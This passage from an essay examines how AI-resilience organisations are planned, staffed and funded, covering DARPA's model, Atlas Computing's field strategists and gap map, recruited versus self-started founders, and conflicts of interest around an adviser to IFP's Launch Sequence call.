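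It is harder to say how often DARPA's programmes lead to something people use. In 2015 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that DARPA's records were too inconsistent to give a reliable success rate. In the ten programmes it studied in detail, the most important reasons technology reached users were demand from the military or companies and DARPA's lasting interest in the area. Good design alone wasn't enough, which fits the adoption problems described earlier.

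Unlike someone who writes a Launch Sequence plan, DARPA's managers have a budget and stay to see what happens. They can also usually choose among existing teams, so they don't have to persuade anyone to leave a job and found an organisation. A resilience funder could imitate this by hiring a retired water engineer for four years and giving her $20 million to help utilities keep water running during cyberattacks. She could try three approaches, drop two and expand the third. The funder would rely heavily on one person's judgement, but she would learn much more than by writing a 2,000-word plan and leaving.

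### Atlas Computing's gap map

Atlas Computing, Miyazono's non-profit, wants people to do this kind of planning full-time. It used to focus on formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind Fisher's drone software. In the podcast episode *Mapping Civilization's Resilience Gaps w/ Dr. Evan Miyazono*, Haimes discusses why it moved to what Miyazono calls field strategy, which means finding important problems that nobody is responsible for, working out what could solve them, and finding the right people to do it.

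Atlas began with lists of problems. In November 2025, Miyazono published a set of opportunities for new organisations, with possible solutions and the skills each would need. By February, Miyazono had also listed about 20 challenges in cybersecurity alone. The AI Resilience Gap Map is Atlas's public attempt to chart what is missing. Such lists and maps help people notice problems, but they don't give funders a project they can fund.

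Field strategists are supposed to turn the entries into organisations. According to Atlas Computing's *Field Strategist*, a job description, they would study a risk and the people affected by it, draft milestones, find early supporters and recruit someone to take over. Each write-up should explain:

- why AI makes the risk worse, and what the proposed solution would look like
- which leading experts could advise, with their confirmation that the solution is plausible
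- which decision-makers would act differently, with their confirmation that the plan is sufficient
- who might fund it, and how they would decide
- what experience the founder needs, and where to find such a person.

The confirmation from decision-makers is the most valuable item on this list because it addresses adoption before anyone spends much money. It is like asking a Linux distributor what would persuade it to switch.

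Atlas Computing wants to recruit experienced professionals to lead most of the new organisations, because it thinks few of these organisations need the brilliant young generalists whom start-up investors like. Being recruited would suit the water engineer better than entering a competition for founders. Atlas planned to hire three to seven strategists, at $140,000 to roughly $200,000 a year, to work mainly on cybersecurity, biosecurity and people's ability to tell what is true.

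According to one job description, a strategist should produce at least two write-ups and introduce one possible founder to funders in the first six months. If employing a strategist costs $200,000 a year, each write-up costs about $50,000, or 2.5% of a $2 million grant. At that rate, five strategists would introduce ten possible founders a year. According to the same job description, a senior strategist should develop three to five organisations at once, spending three to five months on each set, or 7 to 20 organisations a year. That seems very optimistic, because persuading one experienced person to leave a job can take months.

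These were still plans when Miyazono last described them. In November 2025 he hoped the first strategists would start in December or January. In February he was "deep in recruiting and fundraising" and hoped they would start later that quarter. Since then, Atlas doesn't seem to have announced any organisation created this way.

Theorem Labs is the closest thing to a result. Atlas Computing's *Sourcing owners for neglected AI risks* describes how Jason Gross ran experiments on using AI to prove that software is correct, then left to start the company. But Gross had done the early research himself, so he wasn't a stranger taking over a finished plan either.

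The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), a non-profit that creates organisations to steer powerful technology, works in a similar way but gives one person the first two jobs and much of the third. The employee described in FLF's *Principal, Project Development* researches ideas, designs an organisation and chooses its founder. Combining the jobs avoids a hand-over between the strategist and the recruiter but requires someone who is good at both strategy and recruiting.

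### Would a recruited lead care enough?

People often do better work on a project that was their own idea from the start, as one grantmaker said in reply to the Forum post. Someone who took an idea from a list may decide the plan was wrong after three hospitals say no, while a founder who believes in it will keep going after ten. IFP seems to share some of this concern, because it is especially interested in pitches from people who would consider running the project themselves.

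The same grantmaker mentioned Ambitious Impact, a charity incubator, as an important counterexample. Its own researchers choose promising ideas, and it then recruits and trains people to found charities based on them. One of its best-known charities, the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, campaigns for governments to ban lead paint and enforce the ban. The project's founders took up an idea the incubator's researchers had recommended, and evidently cared enough to make it work in several countries.

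But lead paint is an easier case than most resilience projects. Many countries had already banned it, so the founders could show a government a law that worked elsewhere. A team trying to protect hospitals from an attack that hasn't happened yet has no proven defence to show them. Whoever runs a resilience project will probably have to change the plan a great deal, and may find it harder to tell which parts matter if they didn't write it.

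People can also become committed to ideas they didn't come up with. The Forum poster replied that she felt more confident about research ideas that came from more experienced people, and that her work was better as a result. This may be truer of newcomers than of experts with strong opinions.

A funder could find out whether candidates care about a project by paying three of them to spend two months each visiting likely users and rewriting the plan, for about $100,000 in total. One of them might conclude that the project was a bad idea, which would be worth knowing before the funder committed $2 million. The funder would also see how each candidate handled disagreement. If their employers agreed to lend them, the candidates could try the work without resigning from their jobs.

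### The same few planners

Many of the people who design these projects know one another. Miyazono wrote the plan on sleeper agents for the first Launch Sequence, and IFP lists him as a research fellow at Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up FROs. These connections help good ideas spread, but they can spread bad ideas just as well.

Suppose a funder supports 20 projects, and each has a 50% chance of addressing a problem that turns out to matter. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 20 are useless is about one in a million. If all 20 depend on the same assumption, for example that attackers will mainly exploit software flaws, that probability is 50%. On average, ten projects would be useful in either case, but in the second the funder has made one large bet, perhaps without realising it.

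Planners also tend to notice problems they know how to solve. Atlas says it starts from the problem, and its cybersecurity example is a good one. An AI that finds flaws for another AI to fix can also be used to attack software, whereas a mathematical proof can rule out flaws in new software without anyone knowing what the old ones were. But formal proof is what Atlas worked on before it changed direction. A planner who had spent twenty years in hospitals might have started with shared passwords or scanners that no longer receive updates.

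IFP's open call is a partial answer, because anybody can send a pitch and earn money for a new idea. Publishing a gap map also helps, since a water engineer can point out that an entry is wrong. But outsiders first have to hear about the call or the map. A funder could do more by hiring strategists from different professions and asking two of them to study the same problem separately. If a nurse and a network engineer both concluded that a hospital's backup telephones were the weakest point, the funder could be fairly confident that this wasn't just one planner's personal preoccupation.

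### When a funder helps to choose the ideas

Zaremba is one of the five advisers IFP named for the Launch Sequence, so he can influence which ideas become plans, and he may later decide whether the OpenAI Foundation funds them. The overlap may not have been deliberate, because IFP described him as a co-founder of OpenAI when it named him in January, and the Foundation didn't announce his new role until March.

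An author can find out early what a large funder would need to know, and might avoid spending three months on a plan the funder would reject for an obvious reason. Zaremba can also learn about projects that would never have reached him through an application. Atlas asks its strategists to record funders' decision criteria for much the same reason.

The danger is that planners will start to choose problems because a particular funder likes them. The call covers three of the four areas where Zaremba wants to begin, leaving out AI's impact on young people. Most people in the field would have chosen those three anyway, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence. The call's listed ideas also include ways to stop AI developers from gaming safety tests and ways to prove what a company is running on its computers, both of which could be inconvenient for OpenAI. Much of the call is about accelerating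 science rather than resilience.

An adviser's views could still deter people from pitching some ideas, and nobody would know those ideas were missing. In *AI #161 Part 2*, the AI blogger Zvi criticised the Foundation's choice of Zaremba, partly because Zaremba had once dismissed the idea that AI could threaten human survival. Zaremba has since said that such risks "have to be taken seriously", but an author who wants to prepare governments for a loss of control over AI might still worry about his reaction and propose something safer. Someone who wants to set up an organisation to investigate OpenAI's accidents might do the same, because the Foundation has a stake in the company.

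Planners also depend on funders for their own budgets. Atlas was raising money for its strategists while deciding which gaps they should work on, and Miyazono discussed how to guard against "funder capture" in his interview with Haimes. Having several donors would help if they don't all want the same things.

IFP could keep most of the benefits of Zaremba's advice by asking him to comment on plans after its staff had chosen the pitches. It could also name the advisers who reviewed each plan and keep Zaremba out of any decision about a project that would test or criticise OpenAI. Authors would then have less reason to hold back awkward ideas.
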